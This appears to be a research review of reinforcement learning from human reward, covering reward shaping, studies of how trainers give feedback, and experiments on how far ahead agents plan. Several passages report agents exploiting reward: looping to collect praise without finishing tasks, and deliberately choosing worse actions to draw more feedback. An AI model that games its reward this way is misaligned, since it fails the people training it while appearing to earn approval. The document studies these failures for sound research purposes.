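Programmers had encountered positive circuits long before in reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to a task to help an agent learn faster. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm that a simulated bicycle given extra reward for progress towards a goal learned to ride in circles and collect that reward.

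Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The programmer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the corridor with γ = 1, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. A step forward then earns an extra 1, and a step back loses 1. Whatever route the agent takes, the extra rewards add up to the potential where it ends minus the potential where it started. A loop ends where it started, so the extras cancel out.

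With γ below 1, the discounted extra rewards along any route still cancel except for the terms at the two end points. If the potential at the goal is 0, shaping changes the return from a given starting state by the same amount under every policy, so the optimal policies stay the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other extra reward for moving between states preserves the optimal policies in every task, apart from a simple rescaling of the original reward. Some other extra rewards work in particular tasks, but the programmer has to know something about the task to rely on them.

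The most helpful potential is V* itself, the best return available from each state. In the corridor V* is minus the distance to the goal, so the example already uses it. Adding the task reward of −1 to the extra reward gives

- forward: −1 + 1 = 0
- back: −1 − 1 = −2

which are the values of A*. Knox and colleagues derive this in general. A trainer whose ratings equal A* is giving the agent the original task reward plus the best possible shaping.

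*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) includes a proof that, with shaping of this kind, the gap in value between the best action and any other is the same however many steps ahead the agent looks. In the corridor, the gap between forward and back is 2 both for a myopic agent and for one that looks a hundred steps ahead. Under the plain task reward, the gap is 0 for an agent that looks up to three steps ahead, 1 at four steps, and 2 at five or more.

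To give exact advantages, the trainer must have solved the task already, or at least be able to compare each action with the best one. Correct rankings require less knowledge, since she only needs to recognise the best action. But if only the rankings are correct, the agent must choose greedily, because adding up the ratings may bring back the positive circuits.

### How much rating errors cost

People don't rank actions perfectly. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, built on a result by Dimitri Bertsekas to show how much return a greedy agent can lose through errors in its estimates. If every estimate is within ε of Q*, the agent's expected return from any state is at most

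2ε/(1 − γ)

below the best possible.

To see why, suppose action a is the best but the agent takes b. It must have estimated b to be at least as good. The estimate for b may be up to ε too high and the estimate for a up to ε too low, so b's true value is at most 2ε below a's. The agent can make an equally bad choice at every later step, so the total loss is at most 2ε + γ2ε + γ²2ε + …, which adds up to 2ε/(1 − γ).

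The γ in this bound is the discount factor of the task the trainer has in mind. A myopic agent sets its own γ to 0, but its mistakes still have consequences for the rest of the task. With errors of up to 0.1, it can lose up to 2 if the task's γ is 0.9, and up to 20 if it is 0.99. At γ = 1, the formula gives no limit.

A trainer's ratings are rarely on the scale of Q*, so ε must mean the error that remains after the best rescaling. The ratings of +1 and −0.5 convert exactly to the Q* values of −3 and −5, so their ε is 0.

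Singh and Yee also give a bound for agents that estimate state values and work out the best action from the task's known rewards and rules. This bound is smaller by a factor of γ because an error in the next state's value is discounted by one step. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* confirm this bound and add that it is probably loose.

Many errors do no harm. In the corridor, forward is better than back by 2, so the agent still chooses correctly if each estimate is off by less than 1. With errors of 1.1 in the wrong directions, it estimates forward at −4.1 and back at −3.9, and steps back. If it makes the same mistake in every cell, it never arrives. An error slightly larger than a harmless one can therefore keep the agent from ever arriving, which is why the formula gives no limit at γ = 1.

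The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best, and the agent is sure to choose the best action in any state where ε is less than half this gap. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares the action gaps that different programmed rewards produce in one goal-reaching task with γ = 0.95. The gap was about 0.0024 when the programmer rewarded only reaching the goal, and about 0.0485, or twenty times larger, when every step carried a penalty instead. To guarantee the best choice, estimates would have to be accurate to about 0.001 with the goal reward but only to 0.02 with the step penalty.

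Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in return can still mean complete failure at the task. Suppose the corridor's γ is 0.5. Walking to the goal from three steps away then gives a return of −(1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = −1.75, and never arriving gives −2. An agent that wanders forever is only 0.25 short of the optimum, but a trainer who wants the robot to arrive would consider it a failure.

If the ratings are too inaccurate for greedy choice, an agent can combine them with its own planning. In *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) studied agents that use an adviser's estimates of future cost to shape their reward. With perfect estimates, looking one step ahead is enough. The worse the estimates, the further ahead the agent has to plan to come close to the best performance. This planning requires a separate task reward, which an agent that learns only from human reward doesn't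 have.

### Conditions for greedy choice to work

The trainer and the agent have to meet four conditions between them.

- **Foresight.** The trainer must rank the best action first by what it leads to. If a lift to the goal stood one step behind the agent, a trainer who praised every forward step would teach it the longer way. She doesn't have to predict the size of the benefit, and she can misjudge every action except the best as long as she rates none of them above it.

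- **Coverage of states.** The ranking must be right wherever the agent goes. Laud and DeJong define a task's "ideal critical region" as the states that an optimal policy can reach from the start, which in the corridor are only the three cells before the goal and the goal itself. A beginner strays outside this region, and so does an agent whose actions sometimes fail, so the trainer has to cover more ground or the agent has to generalise correctly from what she has rated. Changes to the environment can also make old ratings wrong. If someone blocks the corridor, a greedy agent keeps walking into the barrier until the trainer punishes it often enough.

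- **Consistency.** Whatever the trainer adds to her ratings in a state must be the same for every action there. A bad mood that takes 1 off her rating for forward turns +1 into 0, and a good mood that adds 1 to her rating for back turns −0.5 into +0.5. The agent then steps back. Averaging over many visits helps if her moods have nothing to do with what the agent is doing. If she judges by the learner's current policy, she has to renew her feedback as that policy changes.

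- **Correct attribution.** Each signal must reach the action it was meant for. Suppose that the agent alternates between forward and back while it is learning, and that a share m of every signal goes to the neighbouring action by mistake. Its label for forward becomes 1 − 1.5m, and its label for back becomes −0.5 + 1.5m. The order survives as long as m is below one half. Above that, a trainer with perfect foresight teaches the agent to walk away from the goal.

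## Studies of people: what trainers' feedback expresses

To find out whether trainers meet these conditions, several research groups have recorded how people reward and punish simulated dogs, robots and children. They found that trainers look ahead, though often not in the way TAMER assumes.

### Rewards for the next action

The virtual kitchen where trainers rewarded an untouched bowl comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, a 2006 study by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal. Eighteen people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake, which meant putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them, filling a tray and putting it in the oven. They dragged the mouse up for a positive signal and down for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to +1. They could also click on an object to show that the signal was about it. The instructions called these signals feedback, and Sophie's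 learning algorithm treated them all as reward for what had just happened.

If the trainers had used object rewards as feedback, nearly all of these rewards would have gone to the object Sophie had last used. Instead, 8 of the 18 trainers gave that object fewer than half of their object rewards. Many said afterwards that they had been trying to show Sophie which object to use next. These trainers were thinking ahead, since they could see that Sophie would need the bowl for the cake. But their rewards concerned an action Sophie had not yet taken, so TAMER would have credited them to the wrong action.

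The clickable objects may have encouraged trainers to reward actions in advance. Many people used them less as training went on, and many told the researchers that object rewards didn't seem to work. A trainer with only two keys can't point at a bowl, and the experiment doesn't show how often she would still reward an action in advance. *Teachable robots* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2008) also examines whether a person's reward is compatible with the reward signal these algorithms are designed to use.

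### Praise and silence

On average, 69.8% of the signals Sophie received were positive. Most trainers already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before she behaved correctly, so her progress doesn't explain the bias. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, and some trainers did say they expected her to learn better from positive feedback. Or trainers may have given up on punishment because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, observed the same bias in their own trainers and traced the problem of positive circuits to it.

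A trainer who praises right moves and ignores wrong ones also sends mostly positive signals. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, found that many people train this way. In their task, a dog stands in the middle of the screen and a rat appears every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edges. The dog runs towards one of the four edges and chases the rat away if it picks the right one. The trainer can reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

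Loftin and colleagues sorted 227 training sessions from two studies with volunteers by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right moves and more than half of the wrong ones. In 125 sessions, trainers mostly rewarded right moves and stayed silent after wrong ones. In 93 they usually responded to both, and in only 6 they mostly punished wrong moves and stayed silent after right ones. The remaining 3 sessions had little feedback.

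The volunteers included members of online dog-training groups, where rewarding without punishing is a common method. In the first study, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to use this method. By contrast, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website responded to both right and wrong moves in 446 of 519 sessions and relied mainly on reward in 59. The agent was drawn as a dog, robot, snake or arrow, but its appearance made no significant difference.

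An agent can learn from silence if it knows the trainer's habits. Loftin and colleagues built a learner called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) that uses three numbers to describe the trainer. She misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action she thinks is right with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one she thinks is wrong with probability μ₋. The probabilities of silence are then

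- after a right action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋
- after a wrong action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose the dog has no idea which of its four moves is right, so each has a 25% chance. The trainer misjudges 5% of moves, and she stays silent after 10% of the moves she thinks are right and 90% of those she thinks are wrong. She is therefore silent after 14% of right moves and 86% of wrong ones. After one silence, the chance that the move was right falls from 25% to about 5%. If the trainer had the opposite habit, the same silence would raise it to about 67%. If she were equally likely to stay silent in both cases, the dog would learn nothing from her silence.

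In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the right move for every position in 53% of its sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that averaged the signals as numbers. SABL treated each signal as a label that could be wrong, and it counted only the last signal for each move, so trainers could correct a slip. Its handling of silence can't explain the difference, because in that study it assumed that trainers were equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong moves. A later version, I-SABL, estimates the trainer's habits during training. In the second study, it needed significantly fewer moves than SABL to get everything right.

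Trainers made mistakes fairly often. Loftin and colleagues estimated that 8.5% of the signals volunteers gave were wrong, and one participant admitted to hitting the wrong buttons at first.

A greedy agent that counts silence as 0 can cope with a trainer who only praises or one who only punishes, provided the trainer is consistent. The right move ranks first in both cases, because praise alone gives right moves +1 and wrong ones 0, while punishment alone gives them 0 and −1. But an agent that adds up its rewards can get caught in a positive circuit if the trainer only praises, as in the Kermitbot example.

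### Incentives or messages

A dog that gets a biscuit for walking towards the house could conclude that walking towards the house earns biscuits, or that its owner wants it in the house. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) and *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) examine which conclusion trainers expect learners to draw. They call the first hypothesis reinforcement and the second communication. The 2019 paper includes the 2015 experiments and adds several more.

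When the dog has only one choice to make, the hypotheses predict the same feedback. To separate them, Ho and colleagues used a task with loops, in a garden of three by three tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left and should reach the house at the top right by a four-step path up the left side and along the top. The four tiles at the bottom right are flowerbeds, which it must avoid. After each step, the trainer moves a slider with five marked points: a mild shock (−1), a scolding (−0.5), nothing (0), praise (+0.5) and treats (+1).

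The dog can walk up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the flowerbeds, back to where it started. A trainer who gives +1 for every right step and −1 for every wrong one rewards the three path steps and the last step out of the flowers, and punishes the two steps into them, so the loop earns +2 in total. A dog that takes the signals as messages about which steps are right goes into the house, but a dog that wants treats keeps repeating the loop. A trainer who meant her feedback as an incentive would have to reward the path less or punish the flowerbeds more.

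In the 2015 version, the dog that reads feedback as messages takes the action with the most positive feedback in its current position, as TAMER does. The treat-seeking dog differs from it only if it takes future feedback into account, so the experiment directly tests whether people's feedback suits a myopic learner or one that adds up rewards over time.

For the 2019 article, Ho and colleagues replaced the message-reading dog with one that considers every policy the trainer might have in mind. After a series of signals f₁, f₂, … it updates the probability of each target policy π* by

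P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Each factor is the probability that a trainer who wanted π* would have sent that signal for that action. The garden allows 2,592 policies, few enough for a computer to check them all.

In the first experiment, 39 people rated all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog. Thirty-six of them gave the six-step loop a positive total, and the average was +1.20. Ho and colleagues had also asked whether two scoldings would outweigh several words of praise, and 35 of the 39 people said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. When they used such answers to judge the loops through the flowerbeds, and also counted simple back-and-forth loops on the path, they again found that 36 people had created at least one positive loop.

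Another 80 people did the same task with different labels on the slider. Half saw only labels for physical treatment, such as a tap or a biscuit, and half saw only labels for verbal feedback. The feedback contained positive loops for 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second, so the verbal labels had not caused the result.

These trainers were not giving exact values of the optimal advantage, A*, which can't add up to a positive total. They could still have ranked the actions correctly. In the first experiment, the average rating was −0.03, with no sign of the positivity bias that Thomaz and colleagues saw. Each trainer in that experiment saw every possible move, including all the wrong ones, and had to enter a rating each time. They could choose "nothing", but only about a tenth of the ratings were at or very near that point. The positivity bias may therefore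 depend a good deal on what the agent does and when the trainer has to respond.

The individual ratings are less encouraging for a greedy learner. Fifteen of the 39 people broadly rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rated the tile the dog stepped onto, so they praised it for walking along the path in either direction. If the praise is equally strong both ways, a greedy dog has no reason to walk toward the house rather than away from it. All but 5 of these 16 had mentioned the house when describing the goal in their own words, so most of them knew where the dog was supposed to go. They may have meant to teach it to stay on the path first and to find the house later.

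Trainers might give different feedback to a dog they see learning. In the next experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The researchers had programmed the dog to improve regardless of the feedback, perform perfectly on days 6 and 7, and walk the six-step loop on day 8. Even so, 24 of the 37 trainers gave the loop a positive total, and the average total was +0.67. When 41 other people saw seven perfect days before the loop, the average was +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

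One reasonable objection to these results is that a real dog may not want to walk in circles all day, so a trainer who relies on its laziness needn't worry about loops. Ho and colleagues therefore had people train programs that actually learned from the feedback. In three studies with 180 people each, every participant taught one of six learning programs, four that maximised reward and two that treated feedback as messages. The learner was presented as a dog in two of the studies and as a four-year-old boy called Alex in the third, where he had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

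People taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path. They were much more successful at getting learners to the goal when the learners treated feedback as a message, because the reward-maximising ones tended to collect praise on the way without finishing. A simulated trainer taught all six to complete the task by punishing steps into the flowerbeds or back along the path and otherwise rewarding only arrival at the house.

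The human trainers didn't reduce their rewards for learners that exploited them. In the first of the three studies, they gave slightly larger rewards to the reward-maximisers that could plan ahead, which were the best at finding loops. The trainers may have expected the learner to understand a message, or been unable to work out why it kept turning back. Either way, an agent that adds up this feedback will often learn the wrong thing, and the designer can't count on the trainer to fix it.

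These findings strongly favour agents that don't sum human reward. They are weaker evidence of what trainers' feedback expresses, since a trainer can mark a step as right because she has considered where it leads or because it lies on the route she was told to teach.

### The same step after different behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's ratings depend on what the learner did before. Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles, an "alright" dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest safe route. Participants saw examples of all three before training, and the researchers told them which kind they had.

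Each person watched three walks and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. Only the first two walks differed between the groups. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, whatever feedback it had received. The table gives the ratings for the first step of the third walk.

| First two walks | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
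| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The average rating was positive when the dog had improved and negative in the other two groups. Ratings of the improving dog differed significantly from those in each of the other groups, but those two did not differ significantly from each other. If people were reporting Q*, which doesn't depend on what the dog did earlier, all three groups should have given about the same rating.

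The trainers may still have been looking ahead. An advantage also includes future consequences, so a rating can be far-sighted and still change with the learner's past behaviour. The dog's first step on the long route was to the left, onto a tile where nothing good or bad happened. Someone who praised this step may have seen that it would take the dog around the green tiles, but a trainer who was simply pleased to see the dog avoid its usual mistake would have given the same praise.

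MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage, and they built COACH on this idea, but the match is only partial. A dog that has always taken the long route does no better or worse than usual by taking it again, so the advantage of its first step is 0, yet trainers rated that step −18.3 on average. Under the advantage account, the dog that had got worse should have had the lowest rating, but its average was slightly higher than the unchanged dog's. Trainers may instead have compared the step with the best route, which would make it a mistake, and made an exception for a dog that had just improved.

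Professional trainers do something similar on purpose. MacGlashan and colleagues note that behaviour analysts learn to reward an imperfect action while it is an improvement and to punish it once the learner can do better. These analysts also learn to give larger rewards for larger improvements and to phase out rewards for behaviour the learner has adopted.

Everyone rated the same step, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also have changed their ranking of the available steps. That ranking determines which step a greedy agent takes.

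### Why feedback fades

People gave Cobot, Charles Isbell's chat-room agent, less feedback over time, which could reflect either satisfaction or boredom. The same question arises in the garden experiments, where praise for correct steps on the path fell by roughly 0.03 to 0.05 a day but never reached zero. After seven perfect days, people still gave these steps about 0.43 on average.

The advantage reading predicts falling rewards, but MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that tired trainers would produce the same decline. Letting the agent get worse again could separate the two explanations, because a tired trainer should stay quiet while a satisfied one should start responding. Loftin and colleagues cite earlier research in which a learner's mistakes could bring more feedback. In what seems to be the same line of work, an agent deliberately chose actions it rated as inferior whenever its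 trainer had gone quiet. It received more feedback as a result but performed worse. Tiredness alone doesn't easily explain why trainers would return to correct mistakes.

Feedback doesn't always decline, either. Sophie's trainers gave more signals per action as training went on, at least over the first three quarters, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected the opposite. Sophie learned in sudden jumps that became visible only when she started again after a failure, and several trainers said they gave more rewards once they realised their feedback was working.

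How an agent should respond when praise stops depends on what the praise meant. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, imagine a toddler who tries to open a box while her mother encourages her, and who keeps trying after her mother leaves until the box opens. A learner that worked only for encouragement would eventually lose interest. Ho and colleagues argue that people do better to treat feedback as information about an action's value, which remains useful after the feedback ends. This is close to the idea behind TAMER, but the argument is about how learners should use feedback, and the paper reports no new measurements of what trainers intend.

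### How the screen changes the signal

The interface's display also affects how much feedback people give and where they give it. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues analysed data from 51 people who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. One group used the ordinary interface. A second also saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game, and a third saw a chart of how uncertain the agent was about its moves. The agent counted as uncertain when the board differed from those on which it had received feedback.

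| Chart shown | People | Feedback compared with no chart | Lines per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | 926.5 |
| Lines cleared | 16 | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 390% more | 645.1 |

Both charts led people to give significantly more feedback. The group with the uncertainty chart gave the most, and its agents had the lowest average score. The differences in score were not statistically significant, so the charts may not have affected how well the agents played.

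Li and colleagues suspect that people who saw the uncertainty chart concentrated on shortening its bars, which they could do by giving any feedback, accurate or not. After the early games, this group responded to a wider variety of boards than the others, including many with a tall pile in the middle, where Li and colleagues thought feedback would not help the agent much. The people who saw the score chart responded to a narrower range. An agent that treats every key press as a judgement of its last move can't distinguish presses made partly to change a chart.

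All three averages are far above the 65.89 lines per game in Knox and Stone's 2008 study. Li's agents had a more detailed description of the board, and many trained for much longer. Their scores fit Knox and Stone's suspicion that the early ceiling had more to do with the learning method than with the limits of human foresight.

### Foresight or a familiar route

Most of these experiments can't show whether trainers forecast consequences, because the trainers already knew the solution. Ho and colleagues told people to send the dog along the path and into the house, and checked that they had understood. MacGlashan and colleagues showed the three possible routes in advance. In both cases, a trainer could compare each step with the route she had in mind, without considering what would happen next. In Loftin's task, trainers had no later effects to predict, because the dog's move doesn't affect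 where the next rat appears.

The garden data contain one hint that trainers' rewards resemble action values. In the eight-day experiment, people gave larger rewards for correct steps nearer the house, by about 0.06 per step on a scale with a maximum of 1. Action values can rise in this way because the benefit of arriving is discounted less as the dog gets closer. Labels that only marked steps as right would be equal for every correct step, and so would the optimal advantage, which is always 0 for the best action. But the trainers may just have become more pleased as the dog approached the house. In the longer experiment with 41 people, the increase was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

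A better test needs a task where the trainer has no route to copy. Tetris comes fairly close, since nobody knows which pieces will come later. Li and colleagues recorded the boards, placements and human rewards from their trainers' games. A strong Tetris program could use these records to estimate how each placement affected the rest of the game, and researchers could check whether the trainers' rewards followed that estimate or only the lines cleared at that moment.

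## Experiments that vary how far ahead the agent looks

If agents should act on immediate human reward alone, a trainer should get better results from a myopic agent than from one that also counts future rewards. Knox and Stone made the first direct comparison in 2012 and extended it in 2013 and in their 2014 article. In their main experiments, people trained agents that were identical except for the discount factor γ.

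### Discount factors in earlier systems

Before running any experiments, they collected the discount factors of other systems that learned from a trainer's positive and negative signals. For three of these systems, they had to ask the developers for the number.

| System | Task | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Cobot, the chat-room agent | continuing | 0.7 |
| Sophie, the simulated kitchen robot | episodic | 0.75 |
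| A physical robot trained by human reward | continuing | 0.75 |
| A robot trained by voice | episodic | 0.9 |
| A robot taught by imitation and live feedback | continuing | 0.9 |
| A controller for an artificial limb | continuing | 0.99 |

TAMER discounts future rewards completely, with γ = 0. Knox and Stone point out that the other systems also discounted them more heavily than is usual with programmed rewards. At γ = 0.75, a reward ten steps away counts for about 6% of its full value, compared with 90% at γ = 0.99.

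The artificial limb is only an apparent exception, because its time steps lasted just 5 milliseconds. With a γ of 0.99, a reward one second, or 200 steps, away lost about 87% of its value (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Kermitbot's steps last 0.8 seconds, so with the same γ, a reward one second away keeps almost 99% of its value.

Nobody had pointed out this pattern before. Knox and Stone suspected that positive circuits caused it, since trainers tend to praise more than they punish. In their Tetris and mountain car data, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game.

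### Nineteen recorded trainers

In the first test, Knox and Stone used existing recordings of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents to drive the mountain car. They built a fixed model of each person's rewards from that person's third run, then had a new agent learn from the model's predictions with no trainer present. They did this at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent made 4,000 trips, and a trip ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the goal. The results come from the last 500 trips.

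Agents performed best at low discount factors (γ). With γ = 1, the car never reached the goal within the limit under any of the 19 reward models, which is the worst possible performance. With γ = 0.99, this happened under 18 of the 19.

With γ = 1, the agents learned to collect more reward but did worse at the task their trainers wanted done. Under all 19 models, the predicted human reward per trip was higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents with γ = 1, and each kept driving round roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

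At γ = 1, many agents also drove well at first, some for much longer than others, before their performance collapsed. The collapse was probably delayed because an agent needs time to learn that circling earns reward. A developer who stopped the experiment early could have concluded that γ = 1 worked.

Knox and Stone point out a weakness in this test. The 19 people had trained myopic agents, and trainers probably adapt to the agent they are training. Someone whose agent responds only to immediate reward will tend to judge its latest move. If she saw a far-sighted agent driving in circles, she might start punishing it, but recorded rewards can't change in response to the agent's behavior. But the recordings allowed exactly the same rewards to be used at every discount factor, which no live experiment can do.

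### VI-TAMER

To test live trainers, Knox and Stone needed an agent that was good at maximising any objective they gave it. Otherwise, a far-sighted agent might fail only because it planned badly. They built this agent by combining TAMER with value iteration, a standard planning method, and later named it VI-TAMER.

The agent learns to predict the trainer's reward, Ĥ(s, a), in the same way as TAMER. At the same time, it keeps recalculating the value of every cell in the maze:

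V(s) ← maxₐ [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the cell that action a leads to. For each possible move from a cell, the agent adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of the next cell, and the highest total becomes the cell's new value. The agent takes the action with the highest total from its own cell. At γ = 0 the second term disappears and the agent chooses exactly as TAMER would.

Suppose that in the episodic task the agent predicts a reward of 1 for the last step to the water and 0 for everything else. The first sweep through the maze gives the last cell a value of 1. With γ = 0.99, the next cell back gets 0.99, the one before that gets about 0.98, and the start, 19 steps from the water, eventually gets 0.83. The agent swept the maze every 20 milliseconds, or 40 times per step. Once a new reward entered the model, it could therefore change the start cell's value in under half a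 second, before the robot's next move.

VI-TAMER needs a model of where each action leads and a world small enough to update the value of every state. Kermitbot's maze had only 30 cells, with four possible moves in each, and the agent had a map of it.

### Live trainers in the episodic maze

Knox and Stone recruited people through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to robots with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The trainers first steered Kermitbot to the water three times themselves and then had a practice session. The half whose robots did best earned 25% more. The real session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After Knox and Stone removed faulty recordings and people who had given almost no feedback, the five groups had 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 trainers.

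The higher the discount factor, the fewer robots reached the water all five times. The myopic group (γ = 0) differed significantly on this measure from the groups with γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03), but not from the group with γ = 0.7 (p = 0.44). The experiment therefore supports a low discount factor but doesn't show that it has to be exactly 0.

The trainers adapted to their robots. All ten people with myopic robots gave more reward than punishment, while most of those with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

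In each group, Knox and Stone could separate the robots that reached the water from those that never did using only the trainers' ratio of reward to punishment. The robots with ratios above a threshold failed, and that threshold fell as γ rose. This is what we would expect from positive circuits, but it would be strange if praise were only a sign that the robot was doing well.

The maze is small enough for a computer to check directly for loops whose rewards add up to more than zero. Knox and Stone found at least one such loop in 35 of the 42 reward models. The seven trainers whose models had none had all given far more punishment than reward, and none of them had trained a myopic robot. All ten trainers of myopic robots, the most successful group, had therefore created such a loop, but their robots never looked far enough ahead to exploit it.

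A trainer with a far-sighted robot could have solved the problem by punishing every move. The robot would then have learned to reach the water quickly, because that ended the punishment. The standard programmed reward of −1 per step works this way, but few people would think of teaching like that. The software could also have made every signal negative automatically. Knox and Stone rejected this option because it assumes that every way of ending the task is a success, and they wanted the trainer to decide which endings were successes.

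### The same maze without an ending

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone repeated the experiment but made the maze a continuing task. Reaching the water now started another trip, so it no longer ended the agent's mostly positive reward.

In this version, the trainer's general level of praise also no longer affects which policy is best. If she adds 1 to every reward, then at γ = 0.99 every policy's return rises by 100. The robot can still prefer a loop that gives more reward per step than the whole trip to the water, but a positive total is no longer enough.

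This time the groups had 20 to 23 trainers each, and all the discount factors below 1 worked about equally well. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times within the limit, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. No difference between groups was significant, though the one between 0.99 and 1 came close (p = 0.057). With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The poor result at γ = 1 is unsurprising, since a continuing task usually needs γ below 1.

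In the three groups with γ of 0.9 or less, trainers who gave relatively more reward had more successful robots, so more reward was no longer associated with failure. Knox and Stone describe the γ = 0.99 group as the first known case of people successfully training a far-sighted agent by reward alone.

The disadvantage of looking ahead in the first experiment therefore came from combining mostly positive rewards with a task that ends. Both myopic agents and far-sighted agents in continuing tasks avoid this problem, so the good results of myopic agents in episodic tasks do not prove that trainers' rewards already include a forecast of long-term value.

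The continuing task gives some evidence against one version of that idea. Suppose a trainer reported action values, so that her reward for a correct step rose from 1 at the start to 19 at the last cell. A step back wastes two moves, so she would rate it 2 lower than a step forward from the same cell. The robot would average 10 per step over a whole trip, but 17.5 if it went back and forth next to the water. A robot with γ = 0.99 would stay there, even in the continuing version, and adding a constant to all her rewards wouldn't change this. Since 19 of 23 robots kept reaching the water, most of their trainers were probably not sending signals of this kind. Simple labels for right and wrong moves, or advantages, would fit the result better. However, trainers could hardly express a scale from 1 to 19 with two keys and less than a second per step, so they may have had finer judgements in mind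 than they could send.

### Learning a route or learning a goal

Because the discount factor made little difference on the normal route, Knox and Stone tested what else the robots had learned. They used only robots that had reached the water five times within 300 steps.

In the first test, each robot started from each of ten cells off the shortest route, some of which it might never have visited, and had 100 steps to find the water. Robots with higher discount factors succeeded more often. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 found the water from all ten cells. Some of this advantage may come from experience, because robots with different discount factors may have spent different amounts of time in those cells during training.

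They then blocked a cell close to the water, so the robot had to find a route other than its usual one. The trainers had never judged an attempt to enter a blocked cell, so Knox and Stone set the predicted reward for the two affected moves to 0. Nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 still reached the water within 100 steps. Only 1 of 14 did at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 12 at γ = 1, and none did at γ = 0 or 0.7.

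A myopic robot learns only which move its trainer rated best in each cell. When it meets the obstacle, it may turn back, but in the cell it returns to, the best-rated move is still towards the obstacle. Even a perfect map can't help, because the robot ignores the value of the cell each move leads to. A far-sighted robot can use the map to find another route to the same rewards near the water.

This only works if the trainer's rewards give information about the goal. If a trainer gives +1 for every step along her preferred route and −1 for any other step, even a far-sighted robot can learn only that route from her. Some participants' descriptions of their methods suggest that they trained this way. This may be why 10 of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 failed the obstacle test, although the study did not examine the reason.

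### The burden on the trainer

If a trainer rewards a far-sighted agent only when it reaches the water, the agent can work out the route itself. It could also use its map to decide what to do if someone blocked a corridor, and it might find a shorter route than the one the trainer knew.

With a myopic agent, the trainer has to show which move is best in every cell the agent might reach, which means at least 19 cells for the shortest route and more if the agent strays. If the maze changes, she has to teach the best moves in the affected cells again. In *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, a short description of a TAMER demonstration, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) write that the trainer has to "micromanage" the agent, and they compare its short-sighted choices to those of pets and young children.

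They also explain why a short-sighted agent can be worth the extra work for the trainer. Far-sighted agents are easier to train when they work, but they are much harder to design, and at the time TAMER was better at many complex tasks than the best far-sighted alternative. Also, an agent rewarded only when it reaches the water learns nothing from its trainer until it has found the water once, while step-by-step feedback helps it from the first move.

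### Planning only near the robot

Most interesting tasks have too many states for an agent to recalculate all their values several times a second. Knox and Stone therefore built a second version, aVI-TAMER, which plans by simulating sequences of 40 moves from the robot's current position. It updates nearby cells often and distant ones rarely or never. Many common learning algorithms have the same bias towards nearby states.

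Knox and Stone compared the original agent with a version that planned locally, using the continuing maze at γ = 0.99. The original had 22 trainers and the new version had 19. The original first reached the water after 93 steps on average (median 70), and the new version took 272 (median 250). The new version also made fewer updates per step, a median of 589 compared with 4,800. Knox and Stone doubt that this explains much of the difference, because with four moves available in each cell, quadrupling the number of updates would let the agent search less than one step deeper.

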